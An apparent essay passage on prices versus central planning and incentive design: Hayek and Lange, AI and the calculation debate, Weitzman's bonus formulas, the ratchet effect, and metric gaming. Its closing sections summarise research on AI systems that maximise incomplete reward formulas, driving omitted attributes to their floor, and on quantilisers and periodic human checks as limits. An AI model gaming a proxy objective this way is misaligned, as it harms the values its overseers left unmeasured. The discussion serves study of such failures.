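Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide, but that person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Prices supply this information in a very compressed form. In his example, tin becomes scarcer somewhere in the world, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Tin users don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original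 cause. Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order, not that the result is perfect. He also said that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

Hayek's objection applies only partly to Lange's board, because under Lange's scheme the managers also decide on the spot, using whatever they know, and the board only adjusts prices. The remaining objection is that the board's prices would be coarse and late. A shipper and a merchant can agree on a price tonight for space on a half-empty ship, while a board would set one rate for a whole class of cargo and revise it when the next figures came in. That seems a real disadvantage, but Hayek's essay contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how large the disadvantage is or whether faster reporting could remove it.

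### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), writing that if he had to answer Hayek and Robbins again he would say, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He argued that the market was also a computing device, but a poor, pre-electronic one with long delays and wide swings. Farmers who plant a lot after a year of high prices cause a glut, then plant little and cause the next shortage. Every price change on the way to equilibrium also makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist the adjustment. A computer can work through trial and error without causing these shortages and losses.

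Lange's essay is more moderate than its most famous lines. He accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, or would need too expensive a one, and that the market should handle those. He also kept the market for consumer goods, where shoppers' purchases would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. The claim of "less than a second" depends on the size of the problem, since Shalizi estimates that a detailed Soviet plan would take a thousand years.

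The larger weakness is that Lange answered Hayek's 1930s objection about solving equations but ignored his 1945 objection. Even if a computer solves the equations instantly, someone still has to enter the facts about the half-empty ship.

Lange's best argument in 1967 was that today's prices reflect today's incomes, techniques and tastes, all of which a large investment changes. He said the television industry created the demand for television sets, so a planner deciding whether to build that industry would learn little from current prices. He proposed choosing an objective, such as the largest rise in national income over a period, and computing future shadow prices from it. Hayek's tin example doesn't deal with this problem, because it describes how people adapt to a scarcity that already exists. Private investors face the same uncertainty, but they can disagree and back different guesses,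 while a single plan has to rest on one forecast.

### Does AI weaken Hayek's objection?

Economists returned to the argument once machine learning could find patterns in more records than statisticians had time to read. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, maintain that better computation cannot replace the discovery that happens when businesses compete. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes them on the difference between computation and knowledge. Their point is stronger than the one about the half-empty ship, because the missing information doesn't exist anywhere for a system to collect. Before anyone has sold a faster but less accurate AI service, nobody knows how many customers would pay for it, perhaps not even the customers. Someone has to take the risk of offering it at a price to find out.

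Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technical advances do affect whether planning is feasible, and that the matter is not settled. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, accepts that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle, but still concludes that no AI would enable public institutions to replace the market. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, report the economist Foley's view that computers could now handle the problem Mises raised, which would leave only Hayek's problem in dispute.

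Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most detailed case that AI weakens Hayek's objection. In their model of firms, a headquarters works with local managers, such as those who run a chain's cafés. Each side puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Ownership matters because it determines what each side could earn if they stopped working together. A manager who owns the café can carry on alone, so she has more reason to learn those tastes.

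If the manager cannot pass on her knowledge, the model supports Hayek. The ovens are useless to headquarters without that knowledge, so owning them would give headquarters no extra incentive and would weaken the manager's. The total is therefore higher when she owns the café.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI can record what she knows and pass it on. With two managers, headquarters should own everything if

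λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of that return, before any such multiplication, that a manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, it is enough that coordination raises the return by more than 60%. A further version has N similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them. The condition becomes

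λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With five cafés and α still at 0.2, central ownership is better if λ exceeds 3.25 when headquarters can keep track of two cafés, or 1.3 when it can keep track of all five. AI raises K, so it makes central control easier to justify. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when they fail.

The mathematics assumes that local knowledge will become transferable, but can't prove it. To support this assumption, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of systems that learn from sensor data, transcripts and sales records, and argue that Walmart's analysts may now know more about half-empty lorries and spare stock than a local shopkeeper does. They seem right about this, because much of what Hayek thought could never reach the centre was unrecorded in 1945 and is now recorded automatically.

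Most of their evidence of centralisation predates current AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases show that a headquarters with good data can replace the judgment of local managers. But Walmart still bought its goods at market prices and sold them to shoppers who could go elsewhere, so its computers never had to work out what tin or labour was worth.

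Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why some decisions might stay local. AI systems can fail in rare situations for which there is little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act for itself. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want one. In the slides for their September 2025 talk, which list Hitzig as working at OpenAI, they answer the point about rare situations by saying it "fights the premise of the workshop". The workshop was about transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. Their answer is fair for that workshop, but it makes their conclusion depend on a strong assumption.

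In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge could also flow the other way, from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, the local work is often already written down in a manual, while the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains are at headquarters. Goldfarb suggests that a restaurant owner with advanced AI could do the forecasting and stock planning that once took a large company, and might then leave the chain. He expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm, though he adds that political economy is not his field. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow to local owners, but expect central control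 to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another.

The leap is the weakest part of their case. The model treats knowledge as something a party either has or lacks, so it leaves out managers who have the knowledge and misreport it. A team that wants more chips has the same reason to exaggerate to an AI system as to a human planner. The system may catch some exaggerations by comparing claims with logs, but logs show what a job used, not what the team expected to learn from it. The model also leaves out products that nobody has tried. Large companies do experiment centrally, but they have to decide which experiments to give resources to before they have the results. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on large language models, likewise argues that people who think AI has made Hayek's problem obsolete misunderstand what kind of knowledge these models have.

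Hayek's claim that local knowledge can *never* reach the centre now looks too strong, and computers began to weaken it long before language models. The argument from discovery holds up better. This suggests that a company with one cluster should let a program handle whatever its logs already show, such as which jobs crash or how much memory they need, and use prices or something similar to find out how much a team wants its next result.

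### When to set a price and when to order a quantity

Even a centre that has given up on knowing everything can choose between announcing a price and ordering an amount. The American economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his setting a centre wants a producer to make something. The producer knows its own costs when it decides how much to make, while the centre has to fix either a price or a quantity beforehand. The advantage of the price over the quantity is

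Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Δ is the expected gain in benefits minus costs from using the best price instead of the best quantity. If it is positive, the centre should set a price. C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises as output grows. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as output grows, and it is normally negative because the first units go to the most valuable uses. σ² is the variance of the part of the cost that the centre can't predict, here a shift up or down in the cost of every unit. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better, because σ² only multiplies the result. A price is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″.

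Suppose head office pays its hardware group to repair broken chips. It expects ten repairs a week to be best, because at that point one more repair is worth 20 and should cost 20. Each further repair costs 1 more than the last, so C″ = 1. In a given week, all repairs cost either 2 more or 2 less than expected, with equal probability, so σ² = 4. Head office can order ten repairs, or it can offer 20 for each one and let the group choose how many to do. At that price, the group would stop at eight in an expensive week, because the cost of another repair would have reached 20.

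| B″ | Best number in an expensive week | Under a price of 20 | Under an order for 10 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.67 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| −3 | 9.5 | 8 | 10 | −4 |

When B″ is −0.5, the value of a repaired chip hardly depends on how many others there are. The company should repair fewer chips when repairs are expensive and more when they are cheap, and the price makes the group do roughly that. When B″ is −3, the company badly needs the ninth and tenth chips but has little use for the eleventh and twelfth. The price then makes the group repair too few chips in expensive weeks and too many in cheap ones, so simply ordering ten repairs comes closer to the best number.

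The formula adds up these two effects. If the cost of every unit shifts by a, a producer facing a fixed price changes its output by −a/C″. Adjusting output to costs gains a²/(2C″). The swings in output also contribute B″a²/(2C″²), which is a loss because B″ is negative. Averaging over possible shifts replaces a² with σ², and the sum is Weitzman's Δ.

In a compute cluster, B″ is probably close to zero for a large pool of small research jobs, where a few chips more or fewer make little difference. It is very different for a training run that needs 4,000 chips, which gets nothing from 3,900 and has no use for an extra 100. Weitzman's smooth curves don't describe this jump exactly, but his reason for setting a quantity instead of a price applies even more strongly.

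His result also assumes that the centre can't revise its choice once costs are known, and that surprises in costs are unrelated to surprises in benefits. If repairs tend to be expensive in the weeks when chips are most useful, a price cuts output at the worst time, which strengthens the case for setting a quantity. The clearing price in the earlier examples combines the two methods, because the company has fixed the total at 100 chips and the price only determines who gets them.

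### When the price is wrong

Hayek's tin users could ignore the reason for a price rise, because in his example every possible reason was a real scarcity. Prices also move for other reasons. Suppose chips cost 2 each to make and buyers would take 10 − p thousand of them at a price of p. Competing sellers drive the price down to about 2 and sell 8,000. A single seller earns the most by charging 6 and selling 4,000. Buyers then economise as if chips had become harder to make, and 4,000 chips that people value at more than their cost never get made. A large buyer can also push the price too low by asking for less than it wants.

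A price can also leave out harm to people outside the deal. Suppose an hour of computing costs a company 3 to provide, a customer values it at just over 4, and the company charges 4. Both gain. But if the power station that supplies the electricity does 2 worth of damage to its neighbours' health, the hour costs 5 in total and the trade should not happen. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the damage, which would raise the company's cost to 5 and stop the sale. Because the neighbours' health has no market price, officials have to estimate the damage, probably from a proxy such as tonnes of smoke. A power station then has a reason to reduce the measured smoke instead of the harm.

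Prices also give more weight to the wishes of people who can pay more, as Shalizi complained. If one dose of a medicine is left, a rich patient might offer £10,000 to shorten a mild illness, while a poor patient who will die without it can offer only £500. The rich patient gets the dose. The market has worked as designed, but only someone who thinks money should decide would call the result good.

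Most defenders of prices would correct these faults without abandoning the market. Conversable Economist lists redistributing income to the poor, supporting education and infrastructure, and reducing pollution among the things governments can do while leaving the rest to markets. Each requires someone to choose a number, such as a tax rate or the size of a grant. Similarly, if teams inside a company bid for chips with credits, someone must choose how many credits each team gets. A team with 1,000 credits can outbid a team with 100 for a chip, even when the chip would do more good with the second team.

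## The case for targets that are designed and checked against gaming

Whoever decides how many credits a team gets will probably look at what the team did with its last allowance, which requires some measure of results. Supporters of carefully designed targets accept this, but think most targets fail because they are badly designed, for instance by rewarding one part of a job and ignoring the rest, or by raising the target for everyone who met it. Economists have worked out in some detail how these faults arise, and some of their fixes don't require a better measure.

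### One task measured and one not

In the older economic theory of pay, a worker has a single task. The employer sees only a result that depends partly on luck, so a stronger reward brings more work but also makes the worker's income less certain. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) thought this theory could not explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage, even where the employer can measure output well. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, so pay affects which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work.

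Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test. If a teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, and only basic skills can be measured, the best reward per unit of measured work is, in slightly simplified notation,

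α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c).

B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the other teaching, and k is how much of the other teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. In the denominator, which accounts for risk, σ² is the variance in test scores due to luck, r is how strongly the teacher dislikes risk, and c is how much the reward must rise to get one more unit of measured work. If the test is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and the best reward is B₁ − kB₂.

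Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 10 and teaching it displaces half a unit of other teaching. If the other teaching is worth 4 per unit, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is 8. If the other teaching is worth 10, the best reward is 5. If it is worth 20, the school should pay nothing for test scores, even though basic skills are as valuable as before and the test measures them perfectly. If teaching the basics instead makes the rest easier to teach, the school should pay more than 10.

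Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, in which a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care or the quality of his advice, and without any care the job is worth nothing. The builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and because he finds all the work equally tiring, he will divide those hours as the owner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on speed and none on care. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward it, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

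A builder with some pride in his work would not abandon all care to earn a tiny bonus, and one who does nothing without a bonus can't be hired for a fixed fee. The general conclusion doesn't require such extreme assumptions. The harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the less an employer should pay for the part that is easy to measure.

An employer can also change how tasks are divided between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that with two workers, the employer should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives, even if the two have identical abilities. In a compute cluster, one engineer could earn a bonus for each failed job they restart, while a colleague on a salary helps teams plan their experiments. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A factory worker's speed and quality come from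 the same movements, so they can't be assigned to different people.

An employer who can't reward a task directly can make it more attractive by restricting the activities that compete with it. By this reasoning, a company should be stricter about private business during working hours with an employee on a fixed wage than with a salesperson on commission, who already has a financial reason to spend that time selling.

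Some patterns in business fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees usually keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike hired managers, franchisees benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it while chasing sales. This evidence is only suggestive, because chains don't choose at random which restaurants to franchise.

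### Choosing a measure by what it rewards

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied employers who cannot base pay on their real objective and must use another measure. He showed that such contracts generally fall short of the best result even if the worker doesn't mind risk, and that the size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective. The measure has to move with the objective when the worker changes what she does, and a strong correlation in past records doesn't guarantee that.

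Suppose an engineer can spend effort on repairing faults or on splitting one support ticket into several. A unit of repair is worth 3 to the company and closes one ticket. A unit of splitting is worth nothing and closes two extra tickets. If nobody has ever split tickets, the company's records will show a perfect correlation between closed tickets and repairs.

If the company pays her b for each closed ticket and her effort costs her ½ × (repair)² + ½ × (splitting)², she does b units of repair and 2b units of splitting. The value of the repairs minus the cost of her effort is 3b − 2.5b². The best bonus is 0.6, which gives a net gain of 0.9. If the company could pay for repairs directly, it would pay 3 per unit and the net gain would be 4.5. If it pays 3 per ticket, assuming that a closed ticket still means a repair worth 3, the net loss is 13.5, because most of her effort goes into splitting.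 The company has to compensate her for that effort through her salary if it wants her to stay.

Luck doesn't affect the ticket count in this example, so counting tickets more accurately would not help. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure. The ticket count has no risk but a lot of distortion. The total useful work done on the cluster would have little distortion, because splitting tickets doesn't raise it, but more risk, because it also depends on power cuts and the quality of users' ideas. Managers who want an objective-looking number can easily choose the precise measure when the noisy one would do less damage.

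### A bonus for honest forecasts

A further problem arises when the person who must meet a target also knows best how high it should be. Soviet planners set each factory's output target after consulting its manager. According to Linz's *Ratchet Effect*, the bonus for meeting the target was worth 40 to 60% of a manager's monthly salary. Managers therefore had a strong reason to convince planners that their factories could produce little.

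In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a new bonus formula, which Weitzman analysed five years later in *The new Soviet incentive model*. Paying by the unit would have removed the reason to lie about capacity, but planners needed to know outputs in advance. A tractor factory has to stop if it receives too few engines, and it has little use for unexpected extra ones.

Under the new formula, planners start with a base target and a base bonus. The manager then chooses a forecast, and a higher forecast brings a higher planned bonus. At the end of the year, planners raise the bonus if output is above the forecast and cut it if output is below. Suppose the base target is 100 units and the base bonus is 50. The manager gains 0.5 for each unit she forecasts above 100, gains 0.3 for each unit she delivers above her forecast, and loses 0.8 for each unit she falls short. If she can make 120 units,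 these are her results.

| Forecast | Planned bonus | Adjustment after delivery | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +6 | 56 |
| 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 140 | 70 | −16 | 54 |

She earns the most by forecasting truthfully. While her forecast is below 120, raising it by one unit adds 0.5 to the planned bonus and takes 0.3 off the payment for extra output, a net gain of 0.2. Above 120, each further unit adds 0.5 to the planned bonus but 0.8 to the penalty for a shortfall. Truthful forecasting is best at any rates where the payment for extra output is lowest and the penalty for a shortfall is highest. Soviet rules required both to differ from the planned-bonus rate by at least 30%.

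Managers don't usually know exactly what they will produce. If α is the rate for extra output, β the rate for the forecast and γ the penalty, Weitzman showed that a manager who wants the highest average bonus will choose a forecast that she has a probability of

(γ − β) / (γ − α)

of meeting. With the rates above, this is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If every output between 100 and 140 is equally likely, she will forecast 116. A manager who dislikes risk will forecast less.

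Planners can use the rates to get the kind of forecast they need. Weitzman advised basing β on the value of a unit promised in advance, α on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ on the damage done by an unexpected shortage of one unit. The penalty should be high for something like steel, because a steel shortage disrupts many other factories. He found no sign that Soviet planners had analysed the rates in this way. He also thought the formula might suit large capitalist firms, or government contractors who have reason to overstate a project's cost at the start because they must bear part of any overrun.

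Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. His model assumes that the factory's inputs and mix of products are fixed, so the manager can't reach 120 by making worse goods. The formula rewards accurate forecasts of the measure but doesn't bring the measure closer to what planners want. Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, found that only one bonus function produces an efficient outcome, and that function also fixes the distribution of income among managers. If planners add their views about fair incomes to the objective, they can no longer find an optimal bonus function.

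### When this year's result sets next year's base

The formula works for a single year because the manager can't affect the base. Soviet planners normally based the next target on the previous year's output, a practice Linz calls "planning from the achieved level". A factory that did well got a harder target without a matching increase in materials. People who expect this put in less effort, which is called the ratchet effect.

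Suppose the manager can make 120 units in each of five years. If the base stays at 100, she earns 60 a year, or 300 in total. If each year's output becomes the next year's base, she earns 60 in the first year and 50 in each of the other four, or 260. Under that second rule, she would also earn 260 by making 100 units a year for four years and 120 in the last, which is 80 fewer units in total. If extra output takes any effort, she will prefer to produce less.

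Planners also added an allowance for expected improvements in productivity. If they set the base at 105% of last year's output, one more unit earns her 0.5 this year but costs her 0.525 next year, so she loses by producing it even if it takes no effort. Her forecasts are still honest, because she says she will make 100 units and does.

Weitzman knew about this problem but left it out of his model for simplicity. He expected it to be milder under the new scheme, because planners were supposed to fix the bases and rates for five years at a time. According to Linz, policymakers tried a five-year plan period again during perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, but the ratchet effect remained because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets.

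A planner could solve the problem by promising never to use what the factory's managers reveal, but only if they believe the promise. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies what happens when they don't. In its model, a factory is either ordinary or highly productive, and only its managers know which. The planner sets a bonus for the first year, observes output, and sets a new bonus for the second.

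Suppose the planner pays 10 per unit and deducts a fixed charge of 50. Making y units costs an ordinary factory y²/2 and a productive one y²/4. The ordinary factory makes 10 units and has nothing left after its costs and the charge. The productive factory would make 20 units and keep 50, but the planner would then see how productive it was and raise the next year's charge to take all of its profit. If it makes only 10 units in the first year, it looks ordinary and the charge stays the same. It keeps 25 that year, then makes 20 units in the second year and keeps 50. It therefore earns 75 over the two years by hiding its productivity, compared with 50 if it makes 20 units from the start.

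To discourage hiding, the planner has to pay more at first. In this example, the first year's bonus would have to exceed 14 per unit before the productive factory had any reason to show what it could do. Freixas and his co-authors found that it can even be best to set terms so harsh that an ordinary factory would shut down, because staying open then shows that a factory is productive. They also found that the ratchet effect persists under both the old and new Soviet formulas.

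In the model developed by Freixas and his co-authors, a planner never does worse by committing to a rule for future targets. They suggest that planners rarely do so because a new planner may not feel bound by the last one's promises, detailed long-term plans take a lot of work to write, and planners will want to use what they learn later. The same reasons apply to a company's promise that research teams won't get fewer chips next year because they used them efficiently this year. Freixas and his co-authors also cite earlier work by Holmström in which a rule for revising targets, announced in advance, generally does better than fixed targets.

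Competition for workers may be another way to avoid the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment that found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A plausible reason is that a worker who has shown how much she can do is also more attractive to other employers, so her own firm can't demand more for the same pay. A Soviet factory could not move to another planner. Researchers can leave a company that punishes good results, but a team usually can't take its share of the company's chips with it.

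It is harder to tell how much the ratchet effect matters among managers in ordinary firms. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) used a model of target setting to show that the tests in earlier studies could detect the effect where none existed. It proposed looking instead at whether good past performance makes managers feel that their targets have become harder.

### Making a measure harder to game

David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, recommends in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that designers start by imagining how they would cheat. A company that tried this before adopting an occupancy target would soon think of filler jobs. Manheim also warns that adding a rule against every trick can end up dictating how people work. A school that measures teachers' hours in the classroom gives them less reason to plan lessons. If it then requires set hours of planning as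 well, good teachers lose the freedom to decide what their pupils need.

His best-known tools make it harder for people to work toward the measure instead of the goal. Each has drawbacks, which the guide compares through reasoning and examples, but it does not measure how much gaming any of them prevents.

Diversification means using several measures. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't affect it, so adding even a crude measure of them can help. But extra measures help little if the same trick raises them all. If a company tried to discourage filler on its cluster by scoring teams on jobs completed as well as occupancy, short filler jobs would raise both. Ratings from the people who use the results would be harder to raise with filler jobs, although teams might then spend time flattering the raters.

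Using several measures also requires weights. If a company counts completed jobs and user ratings equally, it has to decide how many jobs make up for a one-point drop in the rating. People will also compare the reward for an hour spent on each measure, so badly chosen weights bring back the problem of the teacher and the test. Keeping the measures separate avoids an arbitrary total, but leaves no way to rank a team that leads on jobs against one that leads on ratings.

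Secrecy can prevent gaming because people who don't know the measure can't aim at it. Schools do this when they write new exam questions each year. Secrecy works best when people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without being told the measure. Otherwise, rewards seem arbitrary and give them little guidance. Employees can also work out the measure by comparing who got bonuses, and a manager whose own results depend on the score has a reason to drop hints. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work better when the organisation uses each one only once.

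With randomisation, people know the possible measures but not which ones will count. Suppose a company draws one of five measures at the end of each quarter to decide bonuses. Padding one measure takes effort worth 4 and earns a bonus of 10 if that measure is drawn. This would be worthwhile if the measure were certain to count, but with a one-in-five chance it earns only 2 on average, so it isn't. Useful work that raises all five measures still earns 10 every time. However, useful work that shows up in only one measure also earns just 2 on average, and a team can do well on four measures and lose its bonus because the company drew the fifth. People who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this, and many people will think it unfair.

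An organisation can also choose the measure after seeing what people did. Manheim suggests deciding only part of the score this way, such as the weights, or keeping the right to discard a measure that shows signs of gaming. If teams know this in advance, they have less reason to pad a figure that may not count. But the feedback comes late, and whoever makes the choice can favour friends or justify a decision already made.

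The employer may also be tempted to choose whichever weights make the bonuses smallest. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) analyses this kind of broken promise, including cases in which managers use their judgment to weight objective measures. An employer keeps an informal promise only while the continuing relationship is worth more than the money saved by breaking it. More accurate objective measures can make the relationship more valuable, so a firm with better numbers should sometimes rely more on judgment. But if the firm could manage well enough on the numbers alone after breaking its word, employees have little reason to trust it. Manheim recommends making the selection process transparent and giving the choice to someone who isn't directly involved.

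## The case for limiting how hard an imperfect objective is pursued

Manheim's remedies are to add to the measure, hide it or choose it late. A more pessimistic view is that any written objective will leave something out, so its owner should also restrain the people or systems pursuing it. AI researchers treat this as a separate problem. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) want both better ways to specify objectives and systems that avoid unintended behaviour when the objective doesn't quite match the designer's intentions.

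Contracts also have gaps, because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes too much effort. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to the problem AI designers face in turning their goals into a reward function, the objective that a learning program trains on. A court can fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties must have meant, but a program that simply maximises a formula has no step for working out what its designers meant.

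### What happens to whatever the formula omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to work out the harm such gaps cause. A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a program a scoring formula that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L, and the program keeps changing the world to raise the score. Each attribute has a minimum value.

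If this process settles on a plan, every attribute missing from the formula ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the program could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase one in the formula, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

In the earlier choice between training runs and serving units, for example, the program will choose 50 training runs and no serving if the company leaves serving out of the formula. At the company's real values of 3 per run and 2 per serving unit, that plan is worth 150, compared with 180 for the best plan. But if a run were worth 5, dropping serving would be the best plan anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the end state "may not even be suboptimal".

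The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they include only those two in the formula the system maximizes. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

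| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Formula's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the formula works.

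When an imperfect objective is pursued as far as possible, how bad the result can get depends on how far the quantities it ignores can fall. Suppose a department has 100 to spend and head office judges it by its spending on visible projects, x, ignoring its reserves, y, which become negative if it borrows. Spending and reserves together can't exceed 100, and the true value to the company is 20√x + y. If the department can't borrow, it spends all 100, which happens to be the best choice, with a value of 200. If it can borrow 300, it spends 400 and the value falls to 100. If it can borrow 800, it spends 900 and the value falls to −200.

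Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. For any level of value, however low, the program will end at or below that level if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The proof assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is usually true when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or uses up more resources than the last.

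### Whether a cluster or a budget meets the conditions

A chip cluster has limited shared capacity, but the theorem also assumes that every attribute uses some of it. Repairs don't fit this assumption well, because a repaired chip adds capacity. A program that maximises training runs will keep repairing chips even if its objective doesn't include repairs, since broken chips can't run training. The omitted uses at risk are those that compete with training runs for chips, such as serving customers, keeping backups or running a speculative experiment.

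The theorem also applies only if the formula rewards every further increase, as a count of completed runs does. If the formula instead sets a target of 30 runs and gives no credit for more, the program has no reason to take chips from anything else after the thirtieth run. The theorem then no longer guarantees harm, but it doesn't guarantee safety either, because the program might still waste the remaining chips.

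No use of a cluster can receive fewer than zero chips, so the worst an allocation can do is leave a use with none. That may delay a side project by a few months, but if it happens to security monitoring, the company could lose its models and customer data. A budget is riskier if its holder can borrow or postpone maintenance, because debts and disrepair can keep growing after spending on them has reached zero.

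The theorem describes a program that pursues one fixed formula to the end. A company that reviews its formula every quarter may stop near the middle row of the table. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for uses the formula omits that compete with the score and could become very bad, but it doesn't show that every incomplete target does harm.

### Holding the rest still, or checking often

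If the program can hold constant every attribute its formula omits, any gain in a suitably chosen formula is a real gain. In the cluster, the company could require 60 serving units and let the program improve only the rest. This works for attributes the company has thought of, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that preventing side effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

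Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who returns regularly to change the formula or switch the program off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the program could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score before the first check. They therefore assume a program that reduces omitted attributes only as far as the score requires. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of the attribute divided by how much of the limit it uses up. In the content example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so the program should pursue revenue. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the person should stop the program.

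The checks must come often enough that the program can't change the world much between them. If the person also has the program trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes each time, and hold the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. The weakness is that the person has to notice how omitted attributes are changing. Community well-being, which was left out of the formula because it was so hard to measure, is just as hard to measure at a quarterly review.

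### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Taylor had already proposed a design, called a quantiliser, that needs no list of side effects. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises her results. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that, say, a human manager would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by the written objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. When q is 1 it imitates the manager, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that managers sometimes take.

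Suppose managers choose among 1,000 schedules with equal probability. One has a flaw that the objective doesn't measure and that does 10 units of harm, so the expected hidden harm of ordinary behaviour is 0.01 units. The flaw also gives that schedule the highest score. A maximiser always picks it and does 10 units of harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 schedules, so it has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one and its expected hidden harm is 0.1 units.

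The same reasoning works for any base distribution. Keeping the top fraction q of actions and discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the approach to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one.

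The owner still has to choose q. If the 1,000 schedules have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, in the same units as the harm, the top fraction q has an average score of about 1 − q/2. The expected harm is at most 0.01/q, so the owner can count on an average of at least 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q after subtracting harm.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
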